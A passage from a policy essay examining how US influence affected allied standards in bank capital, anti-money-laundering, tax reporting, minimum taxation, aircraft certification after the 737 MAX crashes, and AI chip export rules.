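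European banks also lobbied for delay. The Irish Examiner's *Europe to delay bank trading rules by one year, McGuinness says* reported that President Macron of France and the head of Deutsche Bank had pressed the Commission before its first postponement. But they argued that Europe would hurt its banks by moving first, and they could hardly have argued this if the United States had been on schedule. The lobbying and the American delay probably combined to hold back the European rules.

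The most persuasive evidence is that the EU postponed the FRTB, which applies to trading, where European banks compete directly with Wall Street. It started applying the new lending rules in January 2025, with some long transition periods, although the United States had not. European banks face less American competition for German mortgages or loans to small Italian firms. If European governments had simply wanted easier rules, they would have had as much reason to postpone the lending rules too. Britain's decision to delay the whole package is harder to explain by American competition, and its government's wish for faster growth probably played a larger part.

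The delays amount to suppression, although the United States threatened nobody. Announcing another year's delay in the European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year* (2025), Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner responsible, said that the EU "shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom". The delay can be defended, because if strict European rules moved trading to American banks with less capital, the world's financial system would be no safer. Still, European taxpayers would be the ones to rescue a European bank, so some extra safety at home may be worth the lost business.

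By June 2026 the Commission had used up its power to postpone the FRTB, so it turned to a multiplier that offsets increases in capital requirements. If the FRTB raises a bank's requirement for trading risk from 100 million to 125 million euros, a multiplier of 0.8 brings it back to 100 million. The trade association AFME (2026) welcomed the plan because it would effectively cancel the increases until the end of 2029. The European Parliament and national governments had up to six months to object, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026).

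The American plan has also begun to influence the content of allied rules. In May 2026 the Commission was preparing permanent changes to the FRTB to keep competition with the United States fair (Wilkes, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, 2026). By September the PRA was trying to keep up with American changes to trading-risk models (Wilkes, *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*, 2026). Canada introduced the output floor in 2023, but in February 2025 its regulator stopped raising it at 67.5 percent, citing uncertainty about what other countries would do.

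### Members that went ahead

Other members, including Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, South Africa and Switzerland, have already put the final Basel III rules into effect, according to ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*. Japan's largest banks have been using them since March 2024 at the latest, even though they compete with American banks.

Britain also stopped waiting for most of the package. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) set final rules in January 2026, two months before the new American proposal, and most of them are due to start in January 2027. The PRA had earlier estimated that the package would raise large British banks' tier 1 requirements by less than 1 percent, so the two-year delay probably made those banks only slightly less safe. The bigger risk is that regulators will weaken other requirements next. In July 2026 the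 Bank of England announced plans for broader changes to its capital rules, which *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning* (Norman, 2026) described as a loosening.

Europe also weakened some rules for its own reasons, independently of Washington. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU "materially non-compliant" with the earlier parts of Basel III, mostly because of such concessions, including lower capital requirements for loans to small businesses. It rated the United States "largely compliant".

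The Basel accords set minimums, and some members have gone well above them. After the 2008 crisis, Sweden required its four largest banks to hold common equity of 12 percent of risk-weighted assets from 2015. Switzerland set 10 percent for UBS and Credit Suisse, while the accord required 7 percent plus a surcharge of up to 2.5 percent for the most important banks. Credit Suisse still had to be rescued in 2023, and UBS bought it. In June 2025, with the American rules still in doubt, the Swiss government proposed that UBS back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with its own capital, which would require about $26 billion more. UBS objected that this would put it at a disadvantage to foreign banks. The government had a strong reason to insist, because UBS's assets were nearly twice the size of the Swiss economy and no other Swiss bank was large enough to take it over.

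## Money laundering and tax reporting rules

A country that shelters criminal money earns fees from it, while most of the harm falls on the places where the crimes happened. Simmons therefore expected rules against money laundering to spread by political pressure, and they largely did. The United States later threatened foreign banks in a similar way to make them report accounts held by Americans. It has been less willing to follow such rules itself. In 2025 it stopped requiring its own companies to report who owns them, and in January 2026 its multinationals won an exemption from much of a global minimum tax.

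### The Financial Action Task Force

Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from so that its owner can spend it. A common method uses a *shell company*, which exists only to hold money or property. If nobody records the *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately controls the company, the police can trace a payment only as far as the company.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international rules on money laundering. It has only 65 people in Paris, according to Lawfare. It has issued 40 recommendations, which no treaty obliges anyone to follow. They include making money laundering a crime, requiring banks to check their customers and report suspicious payments, and ensuring that authorities can find out who owns a company.

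FATF relies on peer review instead. Officials from other countries visit a country, interview its regulators and bankers, and write a report that the members debate and adopt. They grade the country's laws against each recommendation and separately grade 11 outcomes, such as whether the courts convict launderers. A country can do well on its laws and badly on outcomes.

FATF may put the countries with the worst results on one of two public lists. Countries on the grey list promise to fix particular problems while FATF monitors them. FATF asks other governments to make their banks take extra care with countries on the black list, or to go further and restrict business with them. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the black list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and that FATF removed Bulgaria, Monaco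 and two African countries from the grey list.

### Why governments gave way

FATF published its first list in June 2000, naming 15 "non-cooperative" places that included Russia, the Bahamas, Liechtenstein and Israel. Israel passed its first money laundering law less than two months later, although its parliament was already considering a bill when the list came out. FATF named eight more countries in 2001, and by October 2006 it had removed all 23 from the list.

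The United States could also make a threat of its own. Foreign banks make most dollar payments through accounts at American banks, and since 2001 the US Treasury has been able to order American banks to close those accounts. In December 2002 it named Ukraine and Nauru as possible targets. It dropped Ukraine in April 2003, after the Ukrainian parliament tightened its money laundering law.

Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, thinks that governments rarely need to carry out such threats because banks punish countries themselves. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), she argues that international banks treat a listing as a warning and lend less to the country. The country's own banks then lose business and press their government for new laws. She compared listed countries with others and found that a listing made a country more likely to criminalise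 terrorist financing in the way FATF required. Thailand fits this account well. FATF put it on the black list in February 2012, its parliament passed the missing laws a year later, and FATF removed it from the list in June 2013.

The claim about lending is in doubt. Case, Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, repeated the statistical tests behind it with more complete data, and the effect on cross-border bank lending disappeared. They also found no effect on foreign investment in shares and bonds. But Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, compared individual blacklisted countries with weighted averages of similar countries that FATF had not listed, and found that blacklisting had reduced income per person in some cases.

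Governments may still have changed their laws because of the lists. A government that expects foreign banks to leave may pass the law before any of them do, and lending will then hardly change. Nershi also found that news of major laundering cases did no measurable economic harm to the countries involved. This supports Simmons's premise because it suggests these countries had little reason of their own to adopt the rules.

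In *The Money Laundry* (2011), the political scientist J. C. Sharman described small and developing states that adopted anti-money-laundering rules because larger countries threatened them, because they wanted to look respectable, or because competitors for foreign business had already adopted them. He found little evidence that the rules had reduced laundering.

Sharman's earlier book, *Havens in a Storm* (2006), describes a campaign that failed. In June 2000, the same month as FATF's first list, the OECD named 35 tax havens and threatened to penalise those that did not reform. The havens objected that OECD members such as Switzerland and Luxembourg also had bank secrecy, and many refused to change until those countries did. In May 2001 the American treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, withdrew support for much of the campaign, and the OECD soon dropped its most ambitious demands. Sharman credits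 the havens' argument about double standards with defeating the campaign. The loss of American support probably mattered at least as much, because FATF also had double standards and its campaign succeeded with American support.

### Anonymous companies in practice

Countries have found it easier to pass money laundering laws than to enforce them. FATF estimated that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that only 21 percent had effective ones, according to CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site.

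Under FATF's rules, anyone who sets up companies for clients should find out who those clients are. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers do this, publishing their first results in 2012 and a book, *Global Shell Games*, in 2014. They posed as 21 invented customers and asked for companies that nobody could trace to their owners. Some customers looked ordinary, while others came from countries associated with corruption or terrorism. The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries, according to Griffith University (2012), where Sharman then worked.

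IFC Review reported that 48 percent of the providers that replied did not ask for certified identity documents, and 22 percent asked for no identification at all. Providers in tax havens were significantly more likely to follow the rules than those elsewhere (Federal Tax Crimes, 2012, quoting the study).

American providers did particularly badly. The figures below come from *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a brief from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments.

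| What the email to American providers contained | Emails | Offers with no ID check | Share of emails | Offers that required certified ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary request | 829 | 92 | 11.1% | 3 |
| A mention of FATF's rules | 549 | 54 | 9.8% | 2 |
| A mention of the American tax agency | 553 | 42 | 7.6% | 2 |
| A customer who suggested corruption | 533 | 54 | 10.1% | 1 |
| A customer who suggested terrorism | 557 | 32 | 5.7% | 2 |

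Most providers never answered. Of the 660 or so American replies, 274, or about 42 percent, offered a company without requiring any identification, compared with 22 percent worldwide. Only ten asked for certified documents. Mentioning FATF's rules made a small difference that could easily be due to chance, whereas mentioning the tax agency cut the offers by about a third. American providers seem to have worried far more about their own government than about an international standard.

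The experiment has limits. Some providers that offered a company might have asked for a passport before completing the sale, and some that never replied may have been suspicious. Most of the American providers also broke no American law, because the United States had not adopted this part of the standard. FATF graded the country "non-compliant" on company ownership in 2006 and again in 2016.

The comparison with tax havens therefore suggests that pressure had changed conduct as well as laws. Many havens had been through the listings of 2000 and 2001 and had started to license and inspect the firms that sell companies. Havens that live off this trade may also have had more reputation to protect, so the lists may explain only part of the change. The rules still have large gaps. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* reports that the same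 researchers later approached thousands of banks and other financial firms and found that they continued to accept customers with warning signs of financial crime.

### From FATCA to a common standard

Tax reporting offers one of the clearest examples of conditional access, although it is not a safety standard. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted that it had helped Americans evade tax and paid $780 million. The next year Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts to the US Internal Revenue Service. If a bank refuses, anyone paying it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30 percent of the payment.

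Suppose a bank in Vienna receives $10 million a year in American interest and dividends. If it refused to take part, it would lose $3 million of that, even if it had no American customers. Its only other way to avoid the loss would be to give up its American investments, and few large banks can do without them.

Many countries' privacy laws prohibited such reports, so banks risked breaking either American law or their own. Their governments solved this by changing their laws and signing agreements with the United States. Under the most common kind of agreement, a bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which passes the data on. Britain signed the first in September 2012, and more than 100 governments followed. The United States clearly exported this rule, since few of these governments had planned to send it Americans' account details before Congress made that a condition of full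 access to American markets.

Allied governments then wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. Their banks were already building systems to sort customers by nationality and report them, so adding other countries would cost comparatively little. European law also helped. Under a 2011 directive, a member state that gave an outside country wider cooperation on tax could not refuse the same to other members. Luxembourg and Austria had opposed automatic exchange within Europe for years, but their resistance became hard to sustain once they were negotiating with the United States.

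In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, modelled closely on the American agreements. Each participating country collects details of accounts that residents of other countries hold in its banks and sends them to those countries every year. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

The United States never joined the Common Reporting Standard. Under its FATCA agreements, it promises other countries some information in return, mainly about interest paid to foreign customers, but no account balances and usually nothing about who controls a company that holds an account. It also promised to work towards equal exchange, but Congress has not passed the necessary law. FATCA is a poor substitute for other countries, although American officials say it already provides for automatic exchange. A French resident who moves savings from Switzerland to an American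 account in the name of a Delaware company can avoid a report that the Swiss bank would have sent.

Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage (2020) found that the Common Reporting Standard reduced foreigners' deposits in tax havens by more than a tenth, and that the United States seemed to be emerging as an attractive alternative. In *The Hypocritical Hegemon* (2020), Lukas Hakelberg argues that market power let the United States force other countries to share data while withholding most of its own.

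Even so, the allies have kept the standard. This differs from their response to American hesitation over bank capital, probably because a government that stopped taking part would lose the data it receives from all the others. In June 2026 the OECD asked the United States to improve its information on company ownership (Bloomberg Law (2026), *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information*). The OECD rates the country "largely compliant" with an older standard for exchanging information on request, and a Swiss lawyer thought a lower rating unlikely (Burroughes (2026), *OECD Scolds US On Beneficial Ownership; Ratings Cut Unlikely*).

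### The United States frees its own companies

The United States briefly adopted FATF's standard on company ownership. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and from January 2024 most small companies had to report their owners to FinCEN, the part of the Treasury that fights financial crime. In response, FATF raised the American grade on this standard from "non-compliant" to "largely compliant" (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024).

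On 26 March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Foreign companies registered to do business there must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. The government had originally expected about 32 million companies to report, and the change left about 20,000, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information Americans had already provided.

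The main American reason for cutting back ownership reporting was cost. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) cited estimated labour costs of $21.7 billion for initial reports in the first year and $3.3 billion a year afterwards. It also argued that nearly all small businesses are honest, that foreign companies are riskier, and that banks must ask about ownership anyway when a company opens an account. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promising business owners relief "without compromising our national security".

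The cost argument has some merit, although $21.7 billion spread over 32 million companies is less than $700 each, and companies had already filed roughly 15 million reports. The claim about risk is weaker, because a criminal can avoid the remaining rule by forming a company in Delaware instead of registering a foreign one, and a company that owns a house may never need an American bank account. FinCEN acknowledged that the exemptions could create illicit finance risks. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to restore the requirement, but it remains suspended while the case continues, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

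FATF published its latest review of the United States on 1 December 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the review rated nine of the 11 outcomes high or substantial, but gave the lowest rating to ownership transparency. The other low rating was for supervision outside finance, because the rules largely don't cover lawyers, accountants and estate agents. FATF asked the United States to end the exemption for American owners and gave it three years to act on the main recommendations. Before the report came out, the Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system.

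The United States is not on the grey list, which does not by itself prove favouritism, because listing normally requires poor results across many more outcomes. But the contrast with a weaker country such as Bolivia, which is on the list, is awkward. According to FATF, Bolivia must, among other things, punish breaches of its company ownership rules to get off the list, while the United States has abolished most of its own such rules. The United States also has less to fear from a listing, because banks can move business away from Bolivia much more easily than they can stop using dollars.

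The American retreat does not seem to have led allies to do the same. Britain opened a public register of company owners in 2016, eight years before the American database existed, so it did not need the United States to act first. The exemption hurts allies mostly by giving criminals another place to hide money, much as American encryption rules weakened foreign users' security without any change in foreign law.

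### A minimum tax with an American exemption

The United States had more reason to object to the global minimum tax, because it applied directly to American companies. In 2021 more than 130 governments, including the Biden administration, agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax in every country where they earn profits. If a group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, some government should collect another $10 million.

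That country may collect the money itself, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the group's home country should. If the home country has no such rule, other countries where the group operates can share the top-up. This last step was meant to stop governments from protecting their own companies by staying out. It also allowed European governments to tax an American group on profits earned in America, for example if US research tax credits had pushed its rate below 15 percent.

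On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill containing a retaliatory tax, Section 899. It would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair, by five percentage points a year up to a maximum of 20. On 26 June Bessent announced an understanding with the other G7 countries and asked Congress to drop the measure, which it did within days.

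The G7 had agreed to exempt American groups because existing American law was strict enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). On 5 January 2026, the OECD announced that 147 countries and territories had accepted the exemption. It covers financial years starting from 1 January 2026, and the United States was the only country that qualified at the time, according to RSM. American groups may opt out of both the top-up tax that a parent's country collects and the one that other countries share, but they must still pay domestic top-up taxes. The OECD will review the arrangement by 2029 (Skadden, 2026).

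The American argument has some merit. The United States has had its own minimum tax on foreign profits since 2017, before the global agreement, and companies should not have to satisfy two systems that do the same job. But unlike the global rules, the American tax pools a company's foreign income, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. If the group in the example also earns $100 million in Germany and pays 30 percent there, its average foreign rate is 17.5 percent. It will probably owe nothing more to the United States, whereas under the global rules it would have owed $10 million for the low-tax country.

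This is strong evidence of suppression. The European Union had enacted the minimum tax in 2022, and several other allies had done the same. They agreed to exempt American companies while the retaliatory tax was before Congress, and the United States withdrew the threat as soon as they did. By January 2026 the EU had confirmed that it would apply the exemption in its own rules, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD's Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026). The allies kept the tax for their own companies, which now face stricter rules than their American competitors.

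## Aircraft certification

For decades before 2019, most countries relied largely on the judgment of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when approving American airliners, with good results. That year, after two crashes of a new Boeing jet, almost every other country grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

### Certification and validation

Airlines cannot fly a new model until an aviation authority has approved its design. The manufacturer submits analyses and test results to show that the design meets the safety rules, and the authority then issues a *type certificate*. The country where the aircraft was designed certifies it first. Other countries then *validate* that decision, usually by accepting it, though they may refuse or ask for more data (Lampert and Shepardson, 2026, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*).

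Bilateral agreements keep this second check short. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on the features of an American aircraft that are new or especially important for safety, and accepts the FAA's findings on the rest. The FAA does the same for European aircraft. Canada and the United States signed a similar agreement in 2000.

Deference saves a lot of work. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights to certify its latest model. Repeating even part of that for every country would take years. Few countries build large airliners, so engineers who can judge one are scarce, and a small authority that insisted on checking everything might do it badly.

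The safety record also supported deference to the FAA. After the crashes, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities examined the MAX. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), credited FAA certification with a major role in aviation's excellent safety record. Over five years, the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and U.S. airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years.

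The disadvantage is that one authority's mistake spreads to all the others. Suppose that each authority misses one dangerous flaw in ten. If two authorities check a design independently, only one flaw in a hundred gets past both, but if the second defers to the first, one in ten does. The real benefit of a second check is smaller, because both authorities read the same company documents and use similar methods. Deference also assumes that the first authority understands the design and tells the others which parts need attention, and the FAA did neither with the 737 MAX.

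### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The FAA certified the MAX 8 on 8 March 2017, and EASA accepted it later that month. The aircraft was the fourth generation of a design from 1967. Boeing had to show that the parts it changed, and any parts those changes affected, met newer standards, but much of the rest could stay under older ones.

The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled near a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

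American law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees. Most aviation authorities do the same, which gives them access to expertise they could not easily hire. For the MAX, the FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA office supervising Boeing may have had too few specialists, and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

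Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more powerful. Boeing did not consistently update the safety documents to reflect these changes. The FAA knew MCAS existed, but separate groups each received only fragments of the details. The reviewers thought that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose.

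Pilots did not know about MCAS either, because Boeing had removed it from the draft manual with the FAA's agreement. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of what the system did. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled that group.

Two of Boeing's safety calculations also looked better than they should have:

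- **Reaction time.** Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved only 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees by then. But if pilots took nine seconds, it would move about 2.4 degrees, and it could start again after they corrected it. The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and several in which pilots took much longer.
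- **Probability.** Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no more than one in 10 million. To reach that figure, it counted only a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions. MCAS could then fail as often as once in 10,000 and still pass. The reviewers said this was not a standard way to show compliance.

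Foreign authorities knew even less. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed out to the agency that MCAS was new or critical. EASA's agreement with the United States directed its attention to new or critical features, so the omission kept MCAS out of Europe's review. EASA was relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing. Brazil's authority did better than most, listing MCAS among the changes that pilots had to learn about.

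### The crashes and the groundings

On 29 October 2018 a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with a runaway stabilizer to the flight manual. Other authorities adopted the order and let the aircraft keep flying. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A congressional committee made the estimate public a year later.

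On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Authorities then grounded the aircraft in this order:

| March 2019 | Who grounded the MAX | What the FAA did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | China, then Indonesia | Told other authorities that it considered the aircraft airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU, among others | Announced that it had found no basis for a grounding |
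| 13 | Canada, then the United States | Issued an emergency order |

The FAA was almost the last regulator to ground the MAX. It wanted data connecting the two crashes first. This was reasonable before grounding hundreds of aircraft, but the FAA already knew that a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. On 13 March, satellite tracking showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and Canada and the United States both cited this when they grounded the aircraft.

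The countries that acted on 11 and 12 March had no better evidence than the FAA. They did not need better evidence, because they disagreed with the FAA mainly about how much risk to accept while the evidence was incomplete. They also had less to lose by being cautious, since Boeing is American and several of them had few or none of the aircraft. The United States did not punish any of them.

### Europe's review and the return to service

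Deciding when the MAX could fly again took much more expertise. The FAA led the work on Boeing's repairs, with EASA, Canada and Brazil taking part, but EASA also did its own review of the whole flight-control system. About 20 of its experts worked on the aircraft for around 20 months (EASA, 2020), or up to 33 person-years of work.

EASA audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight computers, and its own pilots flew the modified aircraft. It found that damage to one bundle of wires could also send the stabilizer out of control, and Boeing had to separate the wiring. In a simulator, EASA confirmed that a failed sensor set off so many warnings that the crew had too much to do. Even this review was not completely independent, because EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure after the pandemic limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator.

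The authorities agreed on the main repairs. New software compares both sensors and stops any nose-down command that the crew could not easily correct by hand, and pilots must train in a simulator. This was convergence, because each authority could have refused. Canada and Europe also added their own conditions.

| Authority | Let the MAX fly again | What it added to the FAA's conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
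| United States | 18 November 2020 | |
| Brazil | 25 November 2020 | Nothing, as it adopted the FAA's directive |
| Canada | 20 January 2021 | An option for pilots to silence a false stall warning, with training in how to do it |
| European Union | 27 January 2021 | The same option, and a temporary ban on some high-precision approaches |

The stall warning shakes the control column loudly, and a failed sensor could keep it going for the rest of the flight. The Canadian and European procedure let pilots stop it by pulling a circuit breaker. These differences were small, but no foreign authority had demanded this much before the crashes.

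### What changed in the United States and Europe

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the aircraft without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and the law punishes managers who pressure them. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX (Which?, 2021), but Boeing has issued some of these certificates again since September 2025.

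Europe's review influenced American rules. In January 2021 EASA persuaded Boeing to develop a better way of detecting false angle-of-attack readings, which it would build into the MAX 10 and add to older MAX aircraft. Boeing later needed Congress to exempt the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from the 2020 law's requirement for a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Congress did so in December 2022, on condition that every MAX eventually got the better angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, and airlines have until October 2029 to update the rest of the fleet, according to Ryan.

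EASA and Canada had asked for these improvements nearly two years before Congress required them, so they probably deserve much of the credit. Congress also had its own reason to act, because it needed to justify the exemption. Still, American airlines will have to install equipment that a foreign authority asked for first. This resembles the outcome in the first section's game where an ally that valued strictness enough could raise the leading state's standards.

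Europe now relies less on the FAA. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Patrick Ky, then head of EASA, told a European Parliament committee that the 2011 agreement had gradually reduced his agency's involvement in American projects, and that it would now take a more independent role. EASA still uses the agreement and accepts many of the FAA's findings. But in 2017 it approved the MAX 8 less than three weeks after the FAA did, whereas Ostrower's *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in "months"* reports that Boeing was hoping for European and Canadian approval of the MAX 10 within "months" of the FAA's.

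### What made it possible to disagree

An authority needs legal power to ground an aircraft that another country has certified. EASA had this power under European law, which lets it respond to an urgent safety problem without asking the FAA. EASA could even bind foreign airlines that flew to Europe, as it did in its directive of 12 March 2019 and its replacement, *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021). Any country could use a similar power over its own airspace, even if it had few engineers.

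A country without engineers qualified to judge the repairs could keep the 737 MAX grounded, but eventually it had to trust the FAA, EASA or another large authority. EASA had these engineers because Europe builds its own airliners. It had kept that expertise through years of deferring to the FAA, and would have struggled to hire 20 such specialists after the second crash.

EASA's experts also needed Boeing's design data, test aircraft and simulator. Boeing had a strong incentive to provide them because it could not sell the MAX in Europe without EASA's approval. UK AISI has no such power over AI developers, who let it test their unreleased models voluntarily.

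All these advantages existed in 2017, yet EASA accepted the MAX. It changed its position only after a second crash that visibly resembled the first. A flaw that caused scattered accidents with less obvious similarities might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

### The Gulfstream dispute

In January 2026 the United States put pressure on its ally Canada, which had been slow to accept the FAA's approvals. Gulfstream, an American maker of business jets, had applied for Canadian approval of its G500 and G600 about six years earlier, and of its G700 and G800 in 2024. *Transport Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800* (Lynch, 2026) reports that Europe had approved all four, but Canada had approved none. Gulfstream's main rival is Bombardier, of Montreal.

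On 29 January President Trump announced that the United States was withdrawing certification from Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other Canadian-made aircraft until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. He also threatened a 50 percent tariff on Canadian aircraft. A few days later Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said he expected other authorities to accept its certifications. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Backs Trump's Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026) reported that he wanted them to put as much effort into American products as the FAA put into theirs.

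Withdrawing a certificate over trade would have been unprecedented, according to John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University (Fortune (2026)). Experts also doubted that a president could do it, because the decision normally belongs to the FAA. It would also have been expensive, since Airways' *Visualized* counted 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft flying in the United States, and American Airlines and Delta depend on them for many regional routes. Airline officials warned that other countries could then do the same to American aircraft.

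The United States never carried out the threat. Canada approved the G500 and G600 on 15 February and the G700 and G800 on 23 February, 25 days after Trump's announcement. Steven MacKinnon, the Canadian transport minister, denied that political pressure had driven the decision and pointed out that Gulfstream had already submitted its applications.

He may be largely right about the two older jets. Canada had issued a special technical condition for them on 10 December 2025, seven weeks before the threat, according to Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification*. Canada's certificate also listed requirements beyond the FAA's, although Niles could not establish in *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With ‘Additional Requirements’* whether Gulfstream had already met them.

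The case for suppression is stronger with the G700 and G800. The FAA itself had approved them under a temporary exemption, which gave Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to prove that their fuel systems worked properly in icing conditions. Canada approved both jets about ten months before that deadline, while the icing question was still open (Newsday (2026)). Canada might have approved them anyway, since Europe had already accepted them. But the threat probably hurried the decision, and it meant that a regulator could put its country's aircraft industry at risk by using its ordinary right to ask for more data.

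Giving way did not protect Canada for long. Trade talks collapsed in August, and on 7 September Trump threatened to bar Bombardier from selling aircraft in the United States. He complained again that Canada had blocked Gulfstream, although Canada had approved all four jets more than six months earlier. He dropped the threat on 19 October while visiting Kansas, where Bombardier employs American workers, and promised to take "good care" of them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026).

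## What the US-led AI bloc asks of its members

Two American administrations have set terms for countries that want American AI. President Biden's rule would have rationed chips to most of the world and given more to buyers who guarded them well. President Trump dropped that rule, and has asked partners to secure their supply chains and favour growth when they regulate. Neither adopted O'Keefe and Belfield's proposal to make access depend on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Yet by late 2026 the US government was seeking access to American companies' models before release, and it had forced one company to withdraw two models.

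### Chip quotas under the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule divided the world into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, the UAE | Quotas, with more for approved companies |
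| Countries under American arms embargoes | China, Iran, Russia | Virtually none |

To set the quotas, the Commerce Department scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A country in the middle group could import chips with a combined score of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Its government could double the quota by signing an arrangement to align its export controls and technology security with American practice.

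Approved companies could exceed the quotas. A cloud company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could build data centres in the middle group if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the top group and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. A company with 200,000 chips, for example, could place up to 14,000 in India and up to 50,000 in the middle group as a whole. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company based in the middle group could apply for a separate allowance, which would grow to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

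To be approved, a company had to protect its data centres to the standard American agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data. It also had to guard the buildings, vet its staff, keep track of its chips and limit its dependence on Chinese suppliers. These conditions are somewhat like a safety standard because they govern how a company runs its systems, but their main purpose was to stop China from obtaining chips or stealing models.

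The Diffusion Rule also put export controls on model weights for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Belfield had suggested the same threshold for safety tests, but in the rule it affected only where a company could send the weights and how well it had to protect them. The rule therefore contained many of the mechanisms in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, including graded access and a form of inspection, but not the safety tests that were the purpose of his plan.

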